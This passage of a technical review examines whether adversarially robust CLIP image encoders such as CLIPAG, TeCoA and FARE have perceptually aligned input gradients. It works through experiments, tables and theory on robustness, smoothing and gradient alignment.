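The evidence suggests that they do, but few experiments look at the gradients themselves. For CLIPAG, the direct evidence is a single figure. Most of the other evidence comes from images that researchers made by following the gradients of CLIPAG, TeCoA and FARE models over many steps. These images are much more recognizable than those made the same way with an ordinary CLIP, but they are weaker evidence about any single gradient, because many small steps can add up to a picture that no single step would show.

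### CLIPAG's raw gradients

The figure shows the comparison on photographs and cartoons described earlier. Smoothing brought an ordinary CLIP's gradients somewhat closer to the text, and adversarial fine-tuning brought them closest. Ganz and Elad used a public ViT-B/32 CLIP pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion image-caption pairs.

Applied to CLIP's score, randomized smoothing averages over copies of the image with different Gaussian noise added:

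$$\hat{s}(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\cos(\phi(x+n), \psi(t))\right]$$

The gradient of the smoothed score is the average of the ordinary input gradients at the noisy copies:

$$\nabla_x \hat{s}(x,t) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[g(x+n, t)\right]$$

The parts of the gradient that change from copy to copy mostly cancel out, leaving the parts that stay the same. A larger $\sigma$ makes the smoothed model more robust but less accurate.

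Because smoothing leaves the network's weights unchanged, its partial success suggests that an ordinary CLIP's gradients already contain some structure related to the text, hidden under much stronger noise. CLIPAG's gradients did not need this averaging.

This small test is the only one of CLIPAG in which someone looks directly at input gradients. Ganz and Elad chose the examples themselves, did not ask other people what they could recognize, and did not measure alignment numerically. The figure shows that CLIPAG's gradients can be recognizable, but not how often they are or for which kinds of text.

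The comparison also lacks a control. Unlike the ordinary model, CLIPAG trained on attacked images, but it also trained on about 32 million additional image-caption pairs. Fine-tuning a copy of the ordinary model on the same pairs without attacks would separate the two effects. The extra pairs are probably not the cause of the recognizable gradients, because the ordinary model had already trained on far more data of the same kind and its gradients were still noisy.

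### Swapping the encoder in CLIPDraw

Ganz and Elad also replaced CLIP with CLIPAG in existing tools that use CLIP's gradients to make or edit images, and changed nothing else. If CLIPAG's gradients contain more information about the text, the images should match the text better.

They tested CLIPDraw most thoroughly. This tool makes a drawing out of Bézier curves, which are smooth strokes defined by a few control points. It renders the curves as an image, scores the image against the text, and adjusts the curves to raise the score. If $\theta$ stands for the curves' parameters and $x(\theta)$ for the rendered image, each adjustment follows

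$$\nabla_\theta \cos(\phi(x(\theta)), \psi(t)) = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} g(x(\theta), t)$$

The input gradient $g$ can therefore change the drawing only in ways that the curves allow. Most pixel-level noise cannot be drawn with a limited number of strokes, so CLIPDraw already filters out many adversarial patterns. CLIPDraw still needed multiview augmentation to produce recognizable drawings.

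Ganz and Elad asked ChatGPT for 100 prompts similar to those in the CLIPDraw paper and made a drawing for each one with both encoders, with and without augmentation. They scored the drawings in three ways:

- *Similarity* is the cosine (times 100) between the drawing and its prompt according to another CLIP model. They used two such models, a ConvNext and a much larger ViT-H/14.
- *Retrieval precision* is the share of drawings for which that other model picks the correct prompt out of all 100. Random guessing would give 1%.
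- The *aesthetic score* comes from a CLIP model with an extra layer trained on human ratings of more than 250,000 images, on a scale from 1 to 10. It does not take the prompt into account.

| Encoder | Augmentation | Aesthetic score | Similarity (ViT-H/14) | Retrieval (ConvNext) | Retrieval (ViT-H/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 3.70 | 18.1 | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 3.98 | 26.3 | 19% | 32% |
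| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 4.14 | 31.6 | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 4.31 | 32.0 | 52% | 72% |

The rows without augmentation are the most informative about gradients. The ViT-H/14 matched the ordinary model's drawings to their prompts no better than chance, but it matched about a third of CLIPAG's correctly. This is strong evidence that CLIPAG's gradients contain more information about the text, at least in a form that other CLIP models can use.

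Augmentation helped much more than robust training did. An ordinary CLIP with augmentation reached 70%, more than twice CLIPAG's score without it. With ConvNext, the same comparison gave 31% against 19%. These results support Ganz and Elad's later concession that gradients from single views are not informative enough for realistic images.

With augmentation, it is unclear how much CLIPAG adds, because the two scoring models give different estimates for the same drawings. Retrieval precision rose from 70% to 72% when measured with the ViT-H/14, and from 31% to 52% when measured with the ConvNext. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the first increase could easily be chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

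Without augmentation, CLIPAG's drawing had the higher predicted aesthetic score for 78% of the prompts. Ganz and Elad report this as a preference rate, but no people compared the drawings, and the mean scores differed by only 0.28 points out of 10. A pleasant drawing of the wrong subject could also score well, so the aesthetic score is weak evidence of whether the gradients match the text.

The similarity and retrieval scores have a different problem. They come from CLIP models, and a drawing could contain patterns that raise the scores of several CLIP models without looking like anything to a person. The results for the ordinary CLIP are somewhat reassuring. Its unaugmented drawings were optimized to score well on one CLIP model, but the ViT-H/14 could not match them to their prompts, so the ordinary model's adversarial patterns did not transfer well. Patterns from CLIPAG might transfer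 better, and only human judges could rule that out.

Shared training data could also favor CLIPAG. Its starting weights and the ViT-H/14 scorer were both pretrained on LAION-2B. The ordinary baseline was the ViT-B/32 used in CLIPDraw's code, which seems to be OpenAI's original CLIP, trained on different data. The overlap could explain a small difference in similarity, such as 31.6 against 32.0, but is much less likely to explain the jump from 1% to 32%.

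### VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPStyler

VQGAN+CLIP makes images with a pretrained image generator, VQGAN, whose weights stay fixed. It uses CLIP's gradient to adjust the generator's input until the output matches the text. Ganz and Elad ran it on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. Replacing the ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG raised the average similarity score from the ViT-H/14 from 33.4 to 34.3.

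They consider this notable because the scoring model is not itself robust and is probably closer to an ordinary CLIP than to CLIPAG. The shared pretraining data may have the opposite effect. This test is weak evidence about raw gradients because the generator restricts the output to images it can produce, so even a noisy gradient can lead to a reasonable picture.

CLIPStyler changes the style of a photo to match a text such as "oil painting" or "green crystal". To counter CLIP's noisy gradients, it uses multiview augmentation and trains a small network for each photo to produce the restyled version. Ganz and Elad tested ordinary CLIP and CLIPAG with and without this network. Without it, ordinary CLIP failed completely, while CLIPAG still produced a visible change of style. Both encoders worked with the network, but Ganz and Elad found CLIPAG's results more convincing.

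Removing the style network, like removing augmentation in CLIPDraw, takes away a safeguard, and the ordinary model fails without it. However, Ganz and Elad do not report removing CLIPStyler's augmentation, so the gradients were probably still averages over many views. They also give only example images for this test, with no scores. A style such as oil painting is mostly texture and color, so success here does not show that the gradients contain recognizable objects.

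### GradCAM heatmaps

GradCAM shows which regions of an image a network's output depends on. It multiplies the features in one of the network's deep layers by the gradient of the score with respect to those features, and displays the result as a heatmap over the image. Ganz and Elad applied it to ImageNet photos with the targets dog, parrot, cars and monkey. CLIPAG's heatmaps covered the objects better than the ordinary CLIP's, which were poor.

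They then attacked the photos with 20 steps of PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The attack lowered each photo's similarity to a description such as "a cat" and raised its similarity to the negation, "not a cat". The ordinary model's heatmaps changed considerably, and CLIPAG's changed much less. If every pixel value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of about 12, which is eight times the budget CLIPAG trained on.

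Ganz and Elad suspect that CLIPAG's heatmaps are better because its input gradients are perceptually aligned, but GradCAM computes gradients only back to a deep layer, not to the pixels. A model could therefore have good heatmaps and noisy input gradients, because the noise may arise in the layers before that one. The heatmaps are also coarse. A ViT-B/32 divides the image into only 7 × 7 patches, so a heatmap can show roughly where an object is but not what it looks like. Heatmaps can also be misleading for other reasons. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), a critique of another heatmap method for CLIP, discusses cases where they do not match a model's performance.

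### Other architectures and norms

Ganz and Elad take their shorter runs with other architectures and norms, described above, as evidence that all of these models have PAG. But they judged the models by images made from five prompts with multiview augmentation, not by their gradients. An ordinary CLIP can also produce interpretable images with augmentation. The comparison did not include one, so it is unclear how much of the images' quality comes from robust training.

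The artifacts from ViT-B/16 and the saturated colors from ConvNext may be traces of the architecture that robust training leaves in the gradients. ViT-B/16 cuts the image into 196 patches, compared with 49 for ViT-B/32, and Ganz and Elad suggest that the smaller patches let the optimization make finer changes, which appear as artifacts.

These runs did not vary the budget within one norm and architecture, so they can't show whether a larger budget makes CLIP's gradients clearer. Ganz and Elad expected a small budget to be enough based on findings on plain image classifiers, which Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues studied in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020). Those classifiers were not very robust, but they were about as accurate as standard ones on clean images.

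### TeCoA and FARE

The FARE paper contains no images of gradients, and Schlarmann and colleagues list explainability among the topics they did not examine. Their closest measurement concerns how far the image vectors move. On 500 ImageNet images, they computed the mean squared distance between each fine-tuned encoder's vector and the original encoder's vector for the clean image, both without an attack and under an attack of 4/255:

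| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

An attack moved the ordinary CLIP's vectors very far, but it added comparatively little to the distances for TeCoA and FARE. The robust encoders therefore respond much less to small pixel changes, which suggests that their gradients are smaller. The size of a gradient does not determine what it looks like, since a small gradient can be as noisy as a large one.

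The table also shows that TeCoA moves the vectors of clean images much further from their original positions than FARE does. Some of this shift may be a change in length, which does not affect the gradient of the cosine. If the rest of the shift made TeCoA's image vectors match CLIP's text vectors less well, TeCoA's gradients might be less recognizable than FARE's.

Croce and colleagues provide better evidence. They made TeCoA and FARE versions of a CLIP with a ConvNeXt-B image encoder, using the same data and the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for both. They then made images by following the encoders' gradients, without a generator and without augmentation. In *text inversion*, they searched for an image whose vector matches that of a given text:

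1. Start from a uniformly gray image with a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared distance between the image vector and the text vector, with both scaled to length 1.
3. Change the pixels to reduce this distance, using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
4. Keep the total change within an $\ell_2$ length of 100, and repeat for 500 steps.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos$, so its gradient is the input gradient multiplied by −2. Text inversion therefore follows the gradient that this section examines. Its budget is far larger than the one in training and allows an average change of about 66/255 per value, so this is the large-budget test that Tsipras and colleagues used on image classifiers.

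The ordinary CLIP produced mostly noise, while the robust models produced images with clearly recognizable features of what the text described, including famous paintings and public figures. ImageNet has no classes for these, so the effect was not limited to the classes used in fine-tuning.

*Feature inversion* uses the same procedure, but the target is the vector of a real photo instead of a text. The ordinary CLIP again produced noise. TeCoA and FARE recovered the photo's subject, colors and layout, and sometimes small pieces of writing in it, even though the encoder's output has only 640 numbers and the image has 150,528 values. Starting from different random noise mostly changed minor aspects, such as the position of the subject or whether the image was mirrored.

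Images from feature inversion looked more realistic than those from text inversion. Croce and colleagues suggest that this is due to the *modality gap*, the tendency of CLIP's image and text vectors to lie in separate regions of the space. A text's vector may therefore be one that no image can produce, unlike the vector of a photo.

They also measured the quality of feature inversion on 100 photos from MS-COCO. For each reconstruction, they used several encoders to compute the cosine between its vector and that of the original photo. Two of the encoders were the ordinary DINO, an image encoder trained only on images, and a robust version of it that they had fine-tuned with FARE.

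| Encoder used for the reconstruction | Scored by ordinary CLIP | Scored by DINO | Scored by robust DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

These are the most convincing numbers on the question because DINO is not a CLIP model. It differs from the reconstructing encoders in both architecture and training task, so patterns that exploit a weakness of CLIP are less likely to inflate its scores. Measured with DINO, the ordinary CLIP's reconstructions had almost no similarity to the original photos, while TeCoA's and FARE's had a lot. Measured with the ordinary CLIP, its own noisy reconstructions scored a nearly perfect 0.99, and the recognizable ones scored only 0.64 and 0.70.

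Robust training had a similar effect on DINO. Scored with the ordinary CLIP, reconstructions from DINO got 0.26 and those from robust DINO got 0.52. Robust DINO's images often had a pattern of square patches, which Croce and colleagues attribute to its vision transformer. DINO has no text encoder and FARE's loss uses no text, so an encoder can produce recognizable reconstructions without any text in its training.

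TeCoA did slightly better than FARE. Its images were somewhat sharper and scored higher with both versions of DINO. TeCoA moves the vectors further from their original positions, but this evidently did not make its gradients less useful, at least for matching an image vector. The two models shared a training recipe, so the difference probably comes from the loss. But there is only one model of each kind, and the difference is small compared with the gap between either model and the ordinary CLIP.

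None of this shows what a single gradient of a TeCoA or FARE model looks like. Suppose each gradient has a recognizable part that stays the same from step to step and a noisy part that changes randomly. Over $K$ steps, the recognizable part grows in proportion to $K$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, so after 500 steps the recognizable part is about 22 times stronger relative to the noise than in one gradient. Real gradients don't split this neatly, but a pattern far too faint for a person to see in any single gradient could still dominate the final image. The ordinary CLIP produced noise after the same number of steps, so the robust models' gradients must contain more of the consistent part.

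The results also come from ConvNeXt-B encoders. The FARE and TeCoA models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained are vision transformers, so their gradients may contain more patch artifacts.

Croce and colleagues also tried text inversion with multiview augmentation, which averages over 32 altered copies of the image. With this augmentation, even the ordinary CLIP produced interpretable images, but the robust models' images were clearly better and had much less fine-grained noise.

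Text encoders provide a parallel. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a gradient-based search to try to recover the words of 100 captions from their vectors. With a ViT-L/14 CLIP, they recovered 34.4% of the words using the ordinary text encoder and 46.4% using the robust one. With two larger models, the robust encoder improved recovery by 15.5 and 11.1 percentage points. The recovered words were mostly in the wrong order. The experiment used gradients with respect to text, not pixels, but recovered words can be counted without relying on another network's score.

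### How alignment could be measured

Robust accuracy is related to gradient alignment but is a poor measure of it. Ganz and colleagues trained image classifiers with an objective that directly promotes aligned gradients, and found that better alignment made them more robust. But Aggarwal and colleagues trained classifiers that had aligned features without being very robust. CLIPAG uses a small perturbation budget, which relies on alignment being possible without much robustness, so its robust accuracy would be a poor guide to how clear its gradients are.

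A diffusion model could provide a reference for what the gradient should look like. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they estimate the *score*, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. This is the direction that *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* uses as its reference for plain classifiers, and the robust classifiers' gradients resembled it. For a text $t$, Bayes' rule gives

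$$\nabla_x \log p(t \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid t) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

A text-to-image diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right, one with the text as input and one without it. One could then compare the difference between these estimates with CLIP's input gradient for the same image and text. This would make it possible to compare ordinary, smoothed and robust models numerically on thousands of images. However, it would still measure agreement with another network. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed version of the image, so their scores would first have to be converted to pixels.

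Since PAG is defined by what people recognize, the most direct measure would be a test with people. Participants could look at a single raw gradient and choose which of ten texts it was computed for, so chance would be 10%. Either the original image should not be visible in the gradient, or the texts should be unrelated to that image, because otherwise participants could guess the text from the outline of the original object. This is the human version of the retrieval test that Ganz and Elad ran on CLIPDraw's drawings. It would work for TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG, regardless of their training loss.

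## Why would robustness change what the gradients look like?

A classifier with two inputs can show the basic effect. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, $x_1$, is +1 or −1 and equals the label 90% of the time. The second input, $x_2$, is +0.01 or −0.01, but its sign always matches the label. In an image, $x_1$ would be something a person can see, and $x_2$ a pattern too faint to notice.

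A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign, so its input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ everywhere. In the 10% of cases where $x_1$ disagrees with the label, the classifier is right only if $0.01\,w_2 > w_1$. A perfect classifier must therefore give $x_2$ more than 100 times the weight of $x_1$, so its gradient points almost entirely along $x_2$, the invisible input.

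Now let an adversary change each input by up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. This hardly affects $x_1$, but it can turn $x_2$ from 0.01 into −0.01, and the perfect classifier then gets every example wrong. For a linear classifier, the lowest value that the adversary can give to $y$ times the score is

$$y\,(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) - \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)$$

The second input contributes at most $0.01|w_2| - 0.02|w_2|$, which is negative unless $w_2 = 0$. Adversarial training therefore sets $w_2 = 0$ and relies on $x_1$. The gradient now points only along $x_1$, the visible input, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

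This trade-off also applies to nonlinear classifiers. If the adversary flips $x_2$ in an example with $y = +1$ and $x_1 = +1$, the result is identical to a clean example with $y = -1$ in which $x_1$ disagrees with the label. The classifier must classify both the same way, and examples of the first kind are nine times as common. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 9% robust accuracy.

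Tsipras and colleagues prove the same result for a richer model with one reliable input and many weak ones, which are very accurate only when combined. If the reliable input matches the label with probability $p$, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation.

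One explanation for the recognizable gradients is that people don't respond to tiny pixel changes, so a model trained to ignore them should become more like human vision. This explains why some features disappear from the gradient, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones form a picture.

### The size of the gradient and its direction

The penalty in the linear example has a counterpart for any differentiable score with input gradient $g$. As explained earlier, the most effective small change $\delta$ moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ along the sign of its gradient entry. To first order, it changes the score by

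$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the score is $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, reached when $\delta$ points along $g$. A score that barely changes under attack must therefore have a small gradient, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant within the budget.

This limits only the gradient's size, so something else must determine its direction. Randomly shuffling the gradient's 150,528 entries would destroy any picture in it but leave both norms unchanged.

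Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the size on 10,000 ImageNet images. For the Swin-B vision transformer, the loss gradient had a mean $\ell_1$ norm of 3,892 after standard training and 37.4 after adversarial training. They then trained a Swin-B on clean images only, with a penalty on this norm added to the usual loss. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the three kinds of training gave these results:

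| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Norm penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% |

The penalty thus produced most of the robustness without any attacked images. It depended on smooth activation functions, the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU, a function with a kink at zero. Replacing ReLU with the smooth GeLU made it work about as well as adversarial training. The penalty probably failed with ReLU because the network's gradient can change abruptly between nearby points, so a small gradient at an image doesn't guarantee small gradients around it.

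The penalty also changed what the gradients looked like. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that the gradients of both robust models resemble the input photo, mostly along its edges, while the standard model's look like noise. Ganz and colleagues had written a year earlier that methods which penalize only the gradient's size do not exhibit PAG. The newer pictures contradict this, as do the experiments in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*

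The two-input example suggests how a penalty on the gradient's size can change its direction. Each unit of weight adds 0.02 to the penalty whichever input it goes to, but a unit on $x_1$ moves the score by 1 and a unit on $x_2$ moves it by only 0.01. A classifier that has to separate the classes with a small gradient will therefore use the features that vary most.

### Directions in which images never vary

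Suppose we add a third input, $x_3$, that is 0 in every training example. Its weight $w_3$ has no effect on the training loss, so standard training leaves it at its random starting value. The gradient's entry for $x_3$ then reflects nothing in the data, and an adversary who is allowed to change $x_3$ can exploit it. Adversarial training sets $w_3$ to zero without reducing accuracy.

Real images may have a great many such directions. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images are thought to lie close to a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At any image, some directions run along the surface, toward other plausible images, and the rest lead away from it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* explains PAG by *off-manifold robustness*, meaning that a model responds less to changes that lead off the surface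 than to changes along it.

The first theorem links this property to the gradient. Let $f$ be one output of the model, $u$ a small random perturbation, and $P^\perp$ the projection onto the off-manifold directions. As the perturbation shrinks,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \;\to\; \frac{\|P^\perp g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

The left side is the off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity, and the right side is the off-manifold share of the gradient. The proof replaces $f(x+u)-f(x)$ with $g^\top u$ and averages over the noise. The theorem is close to a restatement, and it doesn't explain why robust training should reduce either share.

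For that, Srinivas and colleagues split a norm penalty into two parts, which are at right angles to each other:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\|g\|_2^2 = \left(\text{loss} + \lambda\|g_{\text{on}}\|_2^2\right) + \lambda\|g_{\text{off}}\|_2^2$$

The model needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part raises the loss. Shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't affect the loss, because all the training images lie on the manifold. A penalty that treats all directions alike should therefore remove mainly the off-manifold part. This argument assumes that training can adjust the two parts independently. One can prove a version of it for linear models, but the researchers say they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks.

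A second theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which knows the true probability of every class. Its gradient for class $i$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

The proof assumes that every term on the right points along the manifold, so the gradient does too. If part of the image is unrelated to the class, such as the background behind a cat or a dog, it contributes equally to every term and cancels out because the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ sum to 1. The remaining gradient shows only what distinguishes the classes.

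The experiments support the account for small image classifiers. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial training, at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072. With little or no robust training, the models were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As the strength increased, three stages followed:

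1. Off-manifold sensitivity fell, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same.
2. The gradients became most similar to a diffusion model's estimate of the score, while the models were still accurate.
3. On-manifold sensitivity fell too. Accuracy then dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the score again.

This evidence depends on the autoencoder's estimate of the manifold and on the diffusion model as a stand-in for human perception. Still, the same pattern appeared with each kind of robust training, and the explanation predicts the decline at the end, which we would not expect if more robustness were always better.

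The off-manifold account does not apply to the input $x_2$ from the first example, which varies in the data and predicts the label perfectly. The best possible classifier uses $x_2$, so the classifier's gradient points in that direction. An ordinary network's noisy gradient may therefore have two sources: directions in which images never vary, and real patterns that people can't see but that help with classification. Robust training can remove the first without losing accuracy, but removing the second lowers accuracy. This division is an inference from the two theories, and neither group of researchers measured how much each source contributes.

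### Smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce these gradients without adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on images with Gaussian noise but never on attacked ones. They adjusted images along its smoothed gradient toward a target class for 300 steps, averaging over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image generated for the solar dish class contained several overlapping dishes. A noise level $\sigma$ of 1.0 tended to produce one complete object, whereas 0.25 scattered features of the object across the image.

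Smoothing also limits the size of the gradient. For a score between 0 and 1, a lemma that Kaur and colleagues cite implies that the smoothed gradient's $\ell_2$ norm is at most about $0.4/\sigma$. CLIP's cosine similarity has twice that range, so its limit is about $0.8/\sigma$. As with adversarial training, this limit doesn't determine the gradient's direction. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers one reason why the direction might improve. It examines how the loss on noisy images changes as the noise level rises, and derives an objective that involves gradient alignment. This explanation agrees with what Kaur and colleagues observed, but it comes from a formula for plain classifiers.

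The network's training on noisy images may matter more than the averaging. With one noisy copy per step instead of 20, the generated images were only slightly less developed, although using fresh noise at each of the 300 steps also averages out some of the randomness. If the training does matter more, that could explain why CLIP's gradients improved only partly when Ganz and Elad smoothed the model without retraining it. Fine-tuning CLIP on noisy images before smoothing it would test this.

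### Resemblance to the input image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from geometry instead. They measure how closely the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's score resembles the image $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|_2}$$

For a two-class linear classifier without a constant term, $\alpha(x)$ is exactly the $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the prediction changes. A more robust classifier of this kind must therefore have a gradient that looks more like the image. In the two-input example with $x = (1, 0.01)$, a perfect classifier with weights $(1, 200)$ has $\alpha \approx 0.015$, so a very small change can fool it. The robust classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ has $\alpha = 1$.

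The identity doesn't hold for deep networks, which have constant terms and aren't linear between one image and the next. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with gradient penalties of different strengths and compared their robustness with $\alpha$. On ImageNet and on handwritten digits, models with a higher median robustness generally also had a higher median $\alpha$. Across images within a single model, the two were strongly correlated for a digit model but showed no visible correlation for an ImageNet model. The link between robustness and resemblance to the input is therefore at best a tendency across models, and it can't explain why the gradient for a particular photo is clear.

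For CLIP, this account also falls short because it explains why a gradient would resemble the image, but not why it would resemble what the text describes. If the image shows a dog and the text is "a cat", a person should be able to find the cat in the gradient, not just the dog's outline. When Croce and colleagues made pictures of paintings and public figures from text, they started from an almost uniform gray image, which gave the gradient nothing to copy. Resemblance to the input may be part of why raw gradients on photos look so clean, but it can't explain the shapes that appeared on the gray image.

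### Training for aligned gradients directly

All of these explanations start from robustness and try to reach aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training classifiers to have aligned gradients and then measuring their robustness. Their loss, for an image $x$ with label $y$, is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g_k(x)\right)\right]$$

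The first term is the usual classification loss. The second uses cosine similarity to compare the classifier's gradient for each of the $C$ classes with a target gradient $g_k(x)$. The loss contains no attacks, because the classifier trains only on unperturbed images, and no norm penalty, because cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's length.

Because no one knows the correct gradients, they tried four sources of targets:

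- *One image*: the difference between an arbitrary training image of class $k$ and $x$.
- *Class mean*: the same, but with the average image of the class.
- *Nearest neighbor*: the same, but with the most similar image from a sample of the class.
- *Score-based*: the difference between a diffusion model's estimates with and without the class as input, at a medium noise level.

They tested the resulting ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

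| Training | Clean | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbor | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

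Every target made the models much more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, and the score-based one came close to adversarial training. Raising its weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 increased $\ell_2$ robustness from 22.53% to 55.39%, and the images made by following the gradients looked more like their target classes. The effect also appeared with other architectures and datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, score-based training raised $\ell_2$ robustness from 2.37% to 25.21%.

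This is good evidence that aligned gradients can cause robustness, at least on small images. But the gradients don't have to be very good pictures. A gradient that points toward one arbitrary photo of a horse is a poor guide to making a given image more horse-like, but training on such targets still gave 46.63%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues improved robustness on full ImageNet just by training the gradients to concentrate on the edges in each photo, a target that contains no information about other classes.

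The gradient's size probably explains the link between robustness and perceptual alignment. To separate the classes by the same margin, the example classifier needs a weight of 1 on $x_1$ or a weight of 100 on $x_2$. A gradient that points along large, visible differences can therefore be much smaller, which makes the classifier harder to attack. If so, penalizing the gradient's size and training its direction should produce similar classifiers. Tracking the gradient's norm relative to the classification margin during Ganz and colleagues' training could test this inference.

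Robustness and alignment are still not the same thing, since the excessively robust models on CIFAR-10 had poorly aligned gradients.

### From classifiers to CLIP

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of classes, whereas CLIP has a different gradient for every text. These gradients are closely related, though. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the image vector, scaled to length 1, with respect to the pixels. Let $s$ be the text vector, also scaled to length 1. Then

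$$g(x,t) = J(x)^\top s$$

The gradient for any text is a linear combination of the rows of the same matrix, $J(x)$, and the text only determines the weights. If robust training reduces noise in the whole matrix, it reduces noise in the gradient for every text.

FARE's loss constrains the whole matrix because it limits how far the image vector can move in any direction. One can therefore derive a bound on the input gradient from Schlarmann and colleagues' theorem about FARE. Let $r$ be the square root of the FARE loss for an image, which is the largest distance between the original encoder's vector for the unperturbed image and the new encoder's vector for any allowed perturbation of it.

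1. For the clean image and any attacked version of it, the new encoder's cosine differs from the original encoder's clean one by at most $2r/\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2$.
2. By the triangle inequality, the attack changes the new encoder's cosine by at most twice that amount.
3. To first order, the worst attack changes the cosine by $\varepsilon\|g(x,t)\|_1$.

Together, these steps give, approximately,

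$$\|g(x,t)\|_1 \;\lesssim\; \frac{4r}{\varepsilon\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2} \quad\text{for every text } t$$

The right side does not depend on the text, so the same limit holds for any prompt, whether "dog" or "a watercolor of a wedding". The bound is an inference from the theorem, and it is loose. A cosine cannot change by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if $r$ is less than half the length of the original vector.

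TeCoA's loss acts on fewer directions at once. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $s_k$ is that class's text vector scaled to length 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,J(x)^\top\left(\sum_{k} p_k\, s_k - s_y\right)$$

To first order, an attack can exploit only this one combination of text vectors for each image. Training therefore mainly protects the differences between the correct class and the most likely wrong classes. It doesn't directly limit the gradient for a text whose vector points in another direction.

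The restriction may be mild in practice. Different training images have different competing classes, and 1,000 class vectors can span all 640 dimensions of the encoder that Croce and colleagues used. Changes to the shared weights can also affect directions that the loss doesn't directly constrain. This would fit their finding that a TeCoA model could generate paintings and images of public figures, and that it reconstructed photos slightly better than FARE. FARE's constraint is algebraically broader, but the experiments don't show that it produces clearer gradients.

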